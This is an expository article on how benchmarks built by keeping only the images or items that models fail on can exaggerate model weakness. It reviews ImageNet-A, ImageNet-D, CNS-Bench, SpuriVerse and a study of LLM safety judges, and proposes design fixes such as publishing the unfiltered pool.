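Researchers can also change the object and leave the cue alone. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five vision-language models on pictures of familiar subjects, such as animals, logos, flags and game boards. The models identified the unmodified subjects and answered counting questions about them with 100% accuracy. On altered pictures, average counting accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers matched a wrong answer the researchers had fixed in advance for each question. The models were evidently giving the usual count instead of counting. Fixing the expected mistake beforehand matters because, once a wrong answer is known, it is easy to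 find something in the picture that seems to explain it.

In *CounterCount* (2026), a similar test, models scored 49.5% on altered images. People scored 97.5%, so the images were fair. Telling the models that some counts might be unrealistic raised their accuracy by only 4.3 points. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) sorts answers to altered images into correct answers, errors that match the model's prior, and other errors. Ordinary accuracy doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

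A low score on a filtered test set does not by itself show that a model relies on shortcuts. Filtering selects images without altering them, and the score counts all wrong answers equally.

### Examples from ImageNet-D

CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled an ImageNet-D image of a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks". It also labelled a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket". In both cases, the wrong answer fits the background.

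Other examples that Zhang and colleagues chose to show do not fit this pattern. CLIP labelled a spatula with a freckled texture "measuring cup" and a painted ladle "mixing/salad bowl". Freckles do not suggest a measuring cup, so these errors look more like ordinary confusions between kitchen objects, which might have happened with a plain spatula too.

None of the examples meets the first condition, because nobody changed only the cue. Stable Diffusion generated each image from scratch, so there is no matching image of the same bench in a park. The bench might be an odd shape or half under water, and CLIP might have misclassified it against any background. CLIP also recognised the object in 96% of the background images in the pool, so an odd background is rarely enough to cause an error.

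Zhang and colleagues also used CLIP to search ImageNet for the photographs most similar to an ImageNet-D image. In the examples they show, the search returned photographs with a similar background, or with an object that often appears in such a background, instead of photographs of the right object. But the search compares whole images, and a photograph of a swimming pool does resemble a picture of a bench in a swimming pool. The result confirms that CLIP encodes the background, as a useful image encoding should. To link this to the errors, the researchers would need to show that searches for images CLIP classifies correctly return fewer matches of this kind.

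The second condition would be fairly easy to check. For their two-way questions, Zhang and colleagues recorded the wrong category that CLIP rated highest for each image. Somebody could count the images, out of the 3,764 background images, whose wrong answer fits the background, and compare that with the count after shuffling the backgrounds at random. Zhang and colleagues do not report this count.

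### Heatmaps and failure types from ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the classifier mistakes they noticed while viewing tens of thousands of candidate photographs for ImageNet-A. Several look like shortcuts based on surroundings. Networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys, and dumpsters with garbage trucks.

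Other mistakes on the list have different explanations. Networks labeled keyboards and calculators "digital clock", and mistook thin radiating lines for harvestmen, which are relatives of spiders. Both mistakes involve things that look alike. Networks also gave a swimming alligator labels that changed erratically from frame to frame, and they labeled other pictures of it "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Water suggests none of these labels, so a single misleading cue is unlikely to explain the errors.

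Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate some of the mistakes with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's answer. They give no numbers for how common each type of mistake is.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, made heatmaps for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet-A photographs. The ResNeXt-50 they used classified only 6% of the photographs correctly. In about 70% of the errors, the highlighted area did not overlap the object.

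That is better evidence than hand-picked examples, but a heatmap for a wrong label will highlight whatever looks most like that label. For a photograph of a lynx on a wooden bridge, the network predicted "park bench", and the heatmap highlighted the bridge. The network may have classified the bridge instead of the lynx, which is different from using a feeder as evidence for "hummingbird". A heatmap also cannot show what the network would have predicted without the bridge.

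### Why failures cannot give the rate of a cause

A feature's frequency among the surviving images does not measure how much it contributes to the surrogates' failures. Suppose a builder generates 9,000 images with odd backgrounds and 1,000 with usual ones, and the surrogates all fail on 4% of each group. The filter keeps 360 images with odd backgrounds and 40 with usual ones. Odd backgrounds then appear in 90% of the hard images, although they had no effect on the failure rate.

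Now suppose the surrogates fail on 4% of the images with odd backgrounds and only 1% of the others. The filter keeps 360 and 10, so odd backgrounds appear in 97% of the hard images. An odd background now makes failure four times as likely, but the filtered set looks almost the same as before. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs to know how many images of each kind the surrogates got right, and the filter has deleted those images. In ImageNet-D's background images, the share would be 100% either way, because every prompt specified a background.

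Studies of failures also miss correct answers given for the wrong reasons, as *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) points out. For example, a model that relies on pasture to recognise cows gets most of them right. The paper also criticises earlier work for proposing explanations of failures without testing them.

ImageNet-A's numbers would not show how common each cause is, even among failures, because the dataset keeps at most 15 photographs per confusion. If the networks had labeled a thousand photographs of some other object "shovel", this limit would have removed nearly all of them.

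### Cropping the objects out of ImageNet-A

Li and colleagues noticed that ImageNet-A's photographs were more cluttered than ImageNet's, with smaller objects and stranger settings, such as stingrays lying on a shore. Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each photograph. After removing pictures that showed several categories or that the volunteers could not recognise, Li and colleagues cropped the remaining 7,373 to the boxes and tested ordinary networks on them.

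| Network | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 5.85% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% |

Some of ResNet-50's 25-point gain would have happened anyway, because filtering had left its score at about zero and any change to the photographs could only raise it. But a retrained ResNet-50 scores just 2% on the unaltered photographs, so chance mistakes probably explain little of the gain. ResNeXt-101, which was not used for filtering, gained 29 points.

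Cropping also makes the object larger, because the network's input stays the same size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and gave each group a smaller input, so that the objects stayed about the same size as in the whole photographs. ResNet-50 then scored 16.94%. Removing the surroundings therefore accounts for about two thirds of its gain, and enlarging the object accounts for the rest.

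Doubling the size of the crops helped most when the objects were small. In the 868 photographs where the object's longer side was between a sixteenth and an eighth of the input's width, it raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%. For the 2,140 largest objects, it raised accuracy only from 11.92% to 13.83%.

The 17 points from removing the surroundings do not measure shortcuts, because cropping removes both clutter and unusual settings. Only an unusual setting could mislead a network the way a missing pasture does. Clutter, such as a chair beside a lynx, distracts the network by giving it a second object to name. Li and colleagues did not test the two separately, for example by moving a stingray from an empty beach to an equally empty seabed.

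Cropping dealt with both the surroundings and the small size of the objects, but ResNet-50 still got three quarters of the cropped photographs wrong, so most of ImageNet-A's difficulty for this network remained. Some of these errors could come from shortcuts inside the box, such as colour and texture, and others from hidden parts, unusual poses or wrong labels.

#### Filtering the photographs a second time

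Li and colleagues also built ImageNet-A-Plus, a version of ImageNet-A with less background. They removed photographs with extremely small objects and those in which ResNet-50 could recognise the object once it was cropped out. They then cropped the remaining 3,286 photographs until the object filled about as much of the frame as it usually does in ImageNet. Two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. EfficientNet-B7 scored 36.33% on the full set, or 49.57% when it was also trained on adversarially altered images.

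People clearly recognise many objects that these networks miss even with little background. The measured gap is biased, though, because the researchers had again kept only the images that a network failed to recognise.

The effect of this second filter is visible in their results. EfficientNet-B7 scored 28.61% on the original, untrimmed versions of the 3,286 photographs, more than nine points below its 38.09% on all of ImageNet-A. Its score was lower even though the photographs with the smallest objects, which ought to be among the hardest, had been removed.

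### Zooming in

*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler change, enlarging each ImageNet-A photograph and keeping only the middle. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, more than half the gain from cropping by hand, without using any information about where the object was. The accuracy of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that was not used for filtering, was 9.64% with standard preparation and 24.69% with this zoom.

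Taesiri and colleagues also made 324 versions of every photograph, one for each combination of 36 sizes and nine positions, and counted a photograph as solved if the network classified at least one version correctly. By this measure, ResNet-50 solved 66.68% of ImageNet-A. That number is hard to interpret because someone guessing at random among 200 categories, independently for each version, would be right at least once for about 80% of the photographs.

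The result for the 36 most useful versions is more informative. ResNet-50 solved 55.68% of the photographs, while independent guessing would solve about 17%. A user would need to know the right answer to pick the right version, so this figure is not accuracy in the usual sense. Taesiri and colleagues had also chosen those 36 because they worked well. Still, the result shows that the network can recognise the object in many of these photographs in some framing.

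When Taesiri and colleagues allowed crops from only one of the nine positions, the share of ImageNet-A photographs that ResNet-50 solved was up to 25 percentage points lower away from the centre than at the centre. The difference was about 23 points on ObjectNet and 1 to 5 points on the other sets they tested. They warn that a model could improve on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the centre rather than getting better at recognising unusual objects.

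CLIP behaved differently. With 324 versions of each photograph instead of one, the share it solved rose from 71.28% to 98.45%, but zooming in on the centre did not improve its ordinary accuracy. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP needs some background to recognise an object. Background is often useful evidence, so a model that uses it is not necessarily relying on a shortcut. Using the background becomes a problem when it outweighs clear evidence from the object itself.

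### Changing one attribute without choosing failures

Researchers can find out how often a cue matters by taking images that no model has filtered and changing one thing in each. Prabhu and colleagues automated this. One model writes a caption for a photograph, a language model changes a single element of the caption, and Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match. The edit might replace huskies pulling a sled with another breed, or move an object to a different background.

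They started from 750 ImageNet photographs in 15 categories where models were already known to rely heavily on context. As a control, they had Stable Diffusion recreate each photograph without edits.

| Model | Original | Recreated without edits | Edited | Drop from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 79.86% | 74.01% | 5.85 points |
| ViT-B | 85.42% | 85.42% | 79.00% | 6.42 points |
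| ConvNeXt | 85.42% | 85.24% | 81.18% | 4.24 points |
| CLIP | 56.25% | 55.90% | 48.27% | 7.98 points |

The models performed almost as well on the recreated photographs as on the originals, so the generator's style does not explain the drops. Background edits changed the models' confidence the most. These drops are about a tenth as large as ResNet-101's 55-point drop on ImageNet-D, even though context matters more than usual in the categories tested.

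Edits that removed the labeled object could explain much of the remaining drop. In a check of 50 edited images, people judged the original label still plausible 95% of the time. If 5% of all the edited images no longer showed the object, that could account for about four of the six points ResNet-50 lost. The check was small, so the true share of such images is uncertain.

#### The plate in the grass

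*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ImageNet classifier got only 2% of the pictures right when Stable Diffusion was asked for "a photo of a plate in the grass". The grass turned out not to be the explanation, though it was the obvious one.

Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's were nearly always empty. Vendrow and colleagues therefore used ImageNet's own plate photographs to teach the generator a new "word" for plates as they appear in that dataset. On images made this way, accuracy was 90% for ordinary plates, 75% for plates in the grass, and 6% for empty plates.

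The grass had some effect, but the missing food mattered far more. The classifier seemed to rely on a shortcut, since food is not what makes something a plate, but it was not the one the prompt suggested. ImageNet-D's images come from plain prompts of the same kind. A prompt for a bench in a swimming pool may change the bench as well as its surroundings, and a reader who sees only the prompt and the wrong answer will tend to attribute the error to the pool.

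### Raising a nuisance gradually

Because *CNS-Bench* strengthens effects such as snow in steps and keeps the layout much the same, every picture has a failure point for each classifier:

failure point = the lowest strength of the effect at which the classifier gives a wrong answer

If a classifier recognises a picture at strengths 0.5 and 1 but not at 1.5, its failure point is 1.5. Because the pictures were not chosen because they fooled classifiers, the share that fail at each strength is a real failure rate for pictures of this kind. The benchmark covers 14 effects, more than 40 classifiers and 192,168 images.

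Failures under snow built up gradually as the effect grew stronger, while most failures under the cartoon style came at a strength of about 1.5. The pattern could also differ between classifiers for the same effect. As the painting style grew stronger, failures of the vision transformer DeiT-3 increased steadily, while ConvNeXt's rose sharply at 1.5. Testing only at a single strong setting would not have revealed this difference.

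The builders suggest that classifiers may have labeled some of the cartoon pictures "comic book", an ImageNet category. If so, the wrong answer would be the one the cartoon style suggests. But the builders give no count, and "comic book" is arguably a reasonable answer for a picture in that style.

Failing at a high strength does not by itself indicate a shortcut either, because the classifier may be unable to see the object. In a separate comparison with real photographs, a ResNet-50 stayed around 95% accurate until the weather effects reached a strength of 1.5. Its accuracy began to fall at 2, most of all in fog, which the builders attribute to fog hiding the object. They also acknowledge that the generator can change other things along with the intended effect, so they cannot always tell whether the effect itself caused a failure.

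On a subset of about 12,000 images with snow or cartoon style, a supervised vision transformer lost an average of 7 percentage points of accuracy. A supervised transformer of the same size, ViT-B/16, lost 60 points on ImageNet-D. The two image sets use different effects, and the 7-point average includes mild settings, but the comparison gives some idea of how much smaller drops tend to be when images aren't selected because models fail on them.

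### Using failures to find causes worth testing

Controlled tests, unlike filters, can only identify causes that someone has already thought of. *CNS-Bench* tests 14 effects chosen in advance. Prabhu and colleagues can change only what a caption describes, and they acknowledge that this may miss changes that are hard to put into words. ImageNet-D tried all 61,811 combinations of objects and attributes, which exposed errors few people would have thought to check for, such as CLIP mistaking benches for swimming trunks.

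Mistakes that several models share are especially useful here because they are less likely to be accidents of one model's training. Filtering can also reduce a model's reliance on real shortcuts. For example, a language model trained on the sentence pairs that AFLite kept depended less on words shared by the two sentences. Hendrycks and colleagues' list can be read as predictions. If networks associate snow with shovels, adding snow around a rake should make them label it "shovel" more often.

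Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a test set by following this idea through. They started from a model's errors, proposed a cue for each and then checked it on new images:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing tests and got 11,225 wrong.
2. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether a misleading cue could explain each error, and which one. This left 1,717 questions.
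3. People reviewed these and accepted 194.
4. Stable Diffusion made ten new images with the suspected cue and ten without it for each question. The correct answer was the same for all twenty.
5. The researchers kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the cue than without it.

In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunlight, and the umbrella may lead a model to answer that it is raining. The new images would then show sunny scenes with and without an umbrella.

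People rejected almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's explanations. One likely reason is that the prompt described the error as most likely due to a spurious correlation. Tests on new images failed to confirm 70 (36%) of the 194 explanations that people found convincing. The lists and captions that accompany ImageNet-A and ImageNet-D rest on the same kind of human judgement but were not tested on new images.

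That check was also lenient. With ten images in each group, a 30-point difference is only three images. If a cue had no effect and a model had a 50% chance of getting each image right, the cue would still pass by chance about 13% of the time. If the results of the three models were independent, the cue would pass on at least one of them about a third of the time. The chance is lower when the models get most images right, but some of the 124 cues are probably false alarms.

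Even where the cue is real, it misleads the model less often than the original errors suggest. GPT-4o had got all 124 original questions wrong, but it scored 15.32% when Yang and colleagues retested it on them, and 47.02% on the new images with the same cues. The researchers note that some of the improvement comes from the new images being simpler, but the cue clearly does not mislead GPT-4o every time.

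The problem also affects OpenAI's o3, which was not used to select the questions. It scored 50.00% on the new images with cues and 85.48% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The two sets differ in more than the cue, so the 35-point gap is only a rough guide to the cue's effect.

The 124 confirmed cues correspond to about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, but this figure does not measure the share of errors that shortcuts cause. GPT-4o may have overlooked many cues when it examined its own mistakes, and both later checks could have discarded real ones.

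Yang and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on images with misleading cues. Its accuracy rose from 35.20% to 78.40% on original questions with cues it had not seen in training, but fell from 81.20% to 67.20% on ordinary questions. They interpret the fall as a sign that the model had relied on shortcuts for some of its ordinary performance. The model may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which helps on trick questions and hurts on ordinary ones. Testing it on questions where the obvious cue points to the right answer would help distinguish these explanations. A model that had learned to look past cues should still get most of these questions right, while one that had learned to avoid the obvious answer should often get them wrong.

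## Designs that separate selection from real weakness

Yang and colleagues tested their suspected cues on new images, which the original mistakes could not have influenced. Builders of filtered test sets can take similar precautions from the start. Some take little extra work, because the builder already has the image pool and has run the surrogates on it.

### Publishing the pool

When builders release the unfiltered pool and every tested model's accuracy on it, readers can separate the effect of filtering from the effect of the new images. Nobody can do this exactly for ImageNet-D's target models. Phang and colleagues published the accuracies of all 18 of their language models on their pool, the full MultiNLI test. These ranged from 60.2% to 90.8%, so readers can see that filtering with the strongest surrogate narrowed a 30-point range to about ten points.

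When a pool is too large to release or check by hand, a random sample of 1,000 images is enough to estimate a pool accuracy of 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points. If people check the labels in the sample less carefully than those in the hard set, the two will differ in their share of wrong labels as well as in difficulty.

A builder can get more out of the same effort by sampling only the images that the filter deleted and publishing the size of each group:

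pool accuracy = share kept × accuracy on the kept images + share deleted × accuracy on the sample of deleted images

Suppose the filter keeps 0.6% of the pool, and a target model scores 32% on those images and 95.4% on a sample of the deleted ones. Its accuracy on the whole pool is then 95.0%, and the selection effect is the 63-point difference between that and its score on the kept images. If the builder also publishes the surrogates' answers, other researchers can estimate how strongly each surrogate's errors correlate with those of any new model.

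Pool accuracy also helps when comparing models of different strength. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% on an ordinary test to 75% on a harder one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the harder test but loses almost three times as much. They therefore measure "effective robustness", a model's score on the harder test minus the usual score on that test of standard models with the same accuracy on the ordinary test.

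For a filtered set, accuracy on the unfiltered pool could serve as the ordinary score. A model with positive effective robustness would then do better on the hard images than its pool accuracy predicts, though perhaps only because it makes different mistakes from the surrogates.

### Filtering ordinary images as a control

Builders can also apply the same filter to ordinary images, as Zhang and colleagues did with ImageNet (Failure). This takes little computing. To make the comparison fair, builders have to check the labels in both sets and give the models the same list of category names.

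Plain generated images would be a better control for ImageNet-D than photographs. The builder would use the same generator to make images of backpacks, without naming a background, texture or material in the prompt, and run the same surrogates on them. The most useful result would be the share of images that all the surrogates misclassify. If that share were 0.2% for plain images and 0.6% for images with odd backgrounds, the odd backgrounds would have tripled the rate of shared failures. The filter cannot inflate this comparison, because each share is calculated from every image in its pool, before filtering.

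Wrong labels can still distort the comparison between the pools. If 0.2% of the images in each pool were mislabelled and no surrogate gave the recorded label for them, measured shared-failure rates of 0.2% and 0.6% would correspond to true rates of zero and 0.4%. People therefore need to check the labels of the images that fooled every surrogate before calculating the rates. Zhang and colleagues report neither rate.

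### Leaving one model out

To give surrogates a meaningful score instead of an automatic zero, a builder can make a separate hard set for each one:

1. Set one model aside.
2. Keep the items that all the other models get wrong.
3. Score the first model on those items.
4. Repeat with each of the other models.

This design requires running every model on the whole pool. It also gives each model a different test, made up of items that other models missed, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The strongest model, for example, is tested on items that weaker models missed.

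*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) applied this method to safety judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's response to a harmful request is itself harmful. The researchers compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 responses. To build a hard set, JudgeStressTest, they balanced the data so that half of the responses were harmful, then kept those that at most one judge had classified correctly. The final set has 971 responses.

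They then held out each judge in turn and selected responses using only the other three. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 54%, 59% and 51%. These three scored 17%, 30% and 23% on the responses that all the other judges had misclassified. The four judges scored between 34% and 45% on the responses that exactly one other judge had classified correctly.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that the hard set captures systemic failures rather than the errors of particular models. The judges' mistakes clearly overlap, since unrelated mistakes would have left the scores above 50%. But the overlap doesn't necessarily mean that some responses are especially hard to judge. With only two possible answers, judges that all tend to answer "harmful" will make many of the same mistakes.

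Suppose each judge answers "harmful" 80% of the time, at random, whatever the response. Each will score 50% on balanced data. The responses that three of them misclassify will almost all be harmless, and the fourth judge will score about 21% on these. On the responses that exactly one of the three classifies correctly, the fourth will score 32%. Both figures are close to the published results, although no harmless response in this example is harder than any other.

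The real judges may well lean this way. Before people labelled anything, the researchers discarded every response that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, rated safe. People considered only 22% of the remaining responses harmful, so most of the pool was harmless responses that StrongREJECT had misjudged. Reporting accuracy separately for harmful and harmless responses would show how far the judges lean.

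Leaving a model out of the selection means it is no longer guaranteed to score zero, but selection still affects its score because the other models' failures determine which images are included. Publishing each model's overall accuracy beside its score on the selected images, as this study does, shows how large the drop is.

### Varied surrogates that nobody scores

Most builders want one fixed test set for everybody. Phang and colleagues recommend scoring a wide range of models on such a set and not using the surrogates to measure its difficulty. Zhang and colleagues mostly follow this advice for ImageNet-D.

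Models closely related to a surrogate are harder to avoid. Leaving them out of ImageNet-D's results would remove the other three CLIP classifiers, as well as LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, which use CLIP's image encoders. The builder could instead select images separately for each model, ignoring any surrogates related to that model. For a CLIP model, that would leave only one of ImageNet-D's surrogates, the supervised ResNet-50.

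Choosing surrogates from different families could spread the filter's penalty more evenly. Phang and colleagues also suggest weighting each item by which models select it, which might make the scored models' rankings more stable.

The researchers doubt that using several surrogates would stop the filter from favouring items with contested labels. Every surrogate they tried had this bias, so combining them would not cancel it out. Filtering would also take much more computation. The test set's builder would still need people to check the labels, or a scoring method that allows for disagreement.

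### Choosing prompts and generating new images

With generated images, a builder can use the surrogates' failures to choose prompts instead of images:

1. Generate a few images from each prompt and find the prompts on which the surrogates often fail.
2. Discard those images.
3. Generate new images from the chosen prompts with new random seeds. The seed determines the noise that the diffusion model starts from, so each new seed gives a different picture.
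4. Have people check the labels without seeing any model's answers.
5. Score every model on the new images, including the surrogates.

Suppose a builder chooses the prompt "a bench in a swimming pool" because a model misclassifies three of the first four images generated from it. The model then misclassifies 12 of 100 new images from the same prompt. Its error rate for this prompt is near 12%, with a plausible range of about 7 to 20%. The 75% from the first four images is too high because the builder chose the prompt for that result.

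With enough prompts, some will seem to expose a weakness just by chance. If a model had a 5% chance of error on every image, whatever the prompt, it would misclassify at least three of the first four images for about 30 of ImageNet-D's 61,811 prompts. Engstrom and colleagues dealt with the same problem in ImageNetV2 by collecting new ratings for images that had been selected using noisy ratings.

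To measure the swimming pool's effect, the builder also needs the error rate for plain benches. If that is 5%, the pool adds about seven percentage points. A hundred images of each kind would not be quite enough to confirm a difference of this size, but 400 of each would be.

#### Minivans and snowplows

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, used a similar design to find out when classifiers mistake minivans for other vehicles. Their prompts varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. They tested 1,230 of these, which covered every combination of values for any three attributes.

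In one study, researchers generated 16 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ranked the prompts by the classifier's median confidence in the wrong vehicle, which kept a few bad images from deciding the ranking. They then measured error rates for the worst prompts on 400 or 1,000 images.

One of these prompts asked for a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. VGG16 labelled 25% of the images "snowplow", while the newer ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1%. ViT-B/16 made this mistake on 300 of 1,000 images, but changing one attribute at a time did not cause the error. ImageNet-D varies only one attribute per image, so it would probably miss such errors.

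Metzen and colleagues do not say whether the larger samples include the first 16 images. If so, the overlap inflates VGG16's 25% by at most about three percentage points.

ConvNeXt-B's low error rate suggests that the images show minivans. But when the researchers found 16 real photographs matching the description, ConvNeXt-B labelled six of them "snowplow", and VGG16 gave eight of them that label. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that error rates on generated images may not carry over to photographs.

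The method also depends on the generator following the prompt. Metzen and colleagues planted known errors in a classifier and checked whether their search could find them. The search worked much better with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with a version of 2.1, which often spread the object's colour into the background. ImageNet-D's images come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, so anyone generating new images with it should check that both the object and the nuisance match the prompt.

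If a prompt usually produces the wrong object, it will still look like a consistent weakness when tested with new seeds. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably detect such cases without a person or some other source of correct labels.

#### Turning failures into descriptions

Wiles and colleagues had a captioning model describe the images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, then used the descriptions as prompts to generate new images. The table compares the failure rates on these new images with those for plain prompts.

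| Object | Plain prompt | Added description | With the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | The background is green | 0.64% |
| Fly | 0.48% | It is on a flower | 4.11% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | It is in a net | 6.31% |

Putting the fly on a flower made the network about nine times as likely to fail, but it still failed on only about one image in 24. A test set of only the failures would not show either fact.

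Zhang and colleagues do not report a retest with new seeds for ImageNet-D. A retest would be feasible, since generating 100 new images for each of 500 prompts would take 50,000 images, probably less than half the number in the original pool. The results would apply only to the chosen prompts, so the researchers would also need to report how many prompts they chose from.

The same caution applies when builders select easy items. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also introduces ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 of 100 kinds of harmful request on which the judges were most accurate. This raised their average accuracy from 57% to 70%. The researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement, so some of it may be due to chance.

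### Skills that the filter removes from the test

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to any use of adversarial filtering for benchmarks. They argue that a benchmark should cover every skill its task requires. If a surrogate already has one of those skills, the filter may remove nearly all the items that test it, and a later model could lack the skill while losing few or no points. For example, if ImageNet-D's surrogates recognised every backpack in a wheat field, the filter would remove those images, and a new model could fail on all of them without lowering its score.

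Filtering can also remove most of the images that a new model gets wrong. In the invented pool with an average miss rate of 5%, the images that all four surrogates miss make up 0.6% of the total. A new model gets 68% of these wrong, but they account for only about 8% of its mistakes on the whole pool. The filter removes the images behind the other 92% because at least one surrogate got them right.

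Bowman and Dahl also warn that filtered tests encourage researchers to build models that are "different without being better". Suppose two new models and the surrogate all score 95% on the pool. A new model whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the surrogate's will score 47.5% on the filtered set, while one with a correlation of 0.2 will score 76%. A developer could gain those 28.5 points just by avoiding the surrogate's training data, so that the new model makes different mistakes.

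The main argument for filtering is that unfiltered tests can no longer tell strong models apart. Bowman and Dahl agree that this is a serious problem. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% removes 5% of a model's errors, as does raising it from 98% to 98.1%, but detecting the second improvement takes about 100 times as much data. They estimate that creating 500,000 examples and having ten people label each one would cost over $1 million. ImageNet-D's pool was so easy that an unfiltered version would have had the same problem.

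Bowman and Dahl would rather make tests larger or harder without relying on a surrogate's mistakes, for instance by having experts add examples where they see gaps. But they accept occasional contests that compare how hard it is to find valid failures for each system. With generated images, a contest could count how many images it takes to find one confirmed failure. A model that fails on one image in 25 is weaker on that pool than one that fails on one in 200, and neither rate depends on another model's mistakes.

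Publishing a sample of the deleted images alongside the hard ones would partly answer the objection, since the test would again cover skills the surrogates already had. The sample would have to be large, though, because most of a new model's mistakes may be among the deleted images.

### What recent builders disclose

JudgeStressTest names all four judges, states the selection rule, and reports overall accuracy alongside the leave-one-out results. It gives no scores for any other judge, so it is unclear whether the set would be hard for a stronger one.

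KMMMU, a Korean exam benchmark from 2026, reports how many questions it started with and how many it kept. But the surrogates were run in turn to save money, so only the first one answered the whole pool. Running the other three on a random 1,000 of the original questions would estimate their accuracy on the whole pool too, at about 1.5% of the cost of running them on all 68,000.
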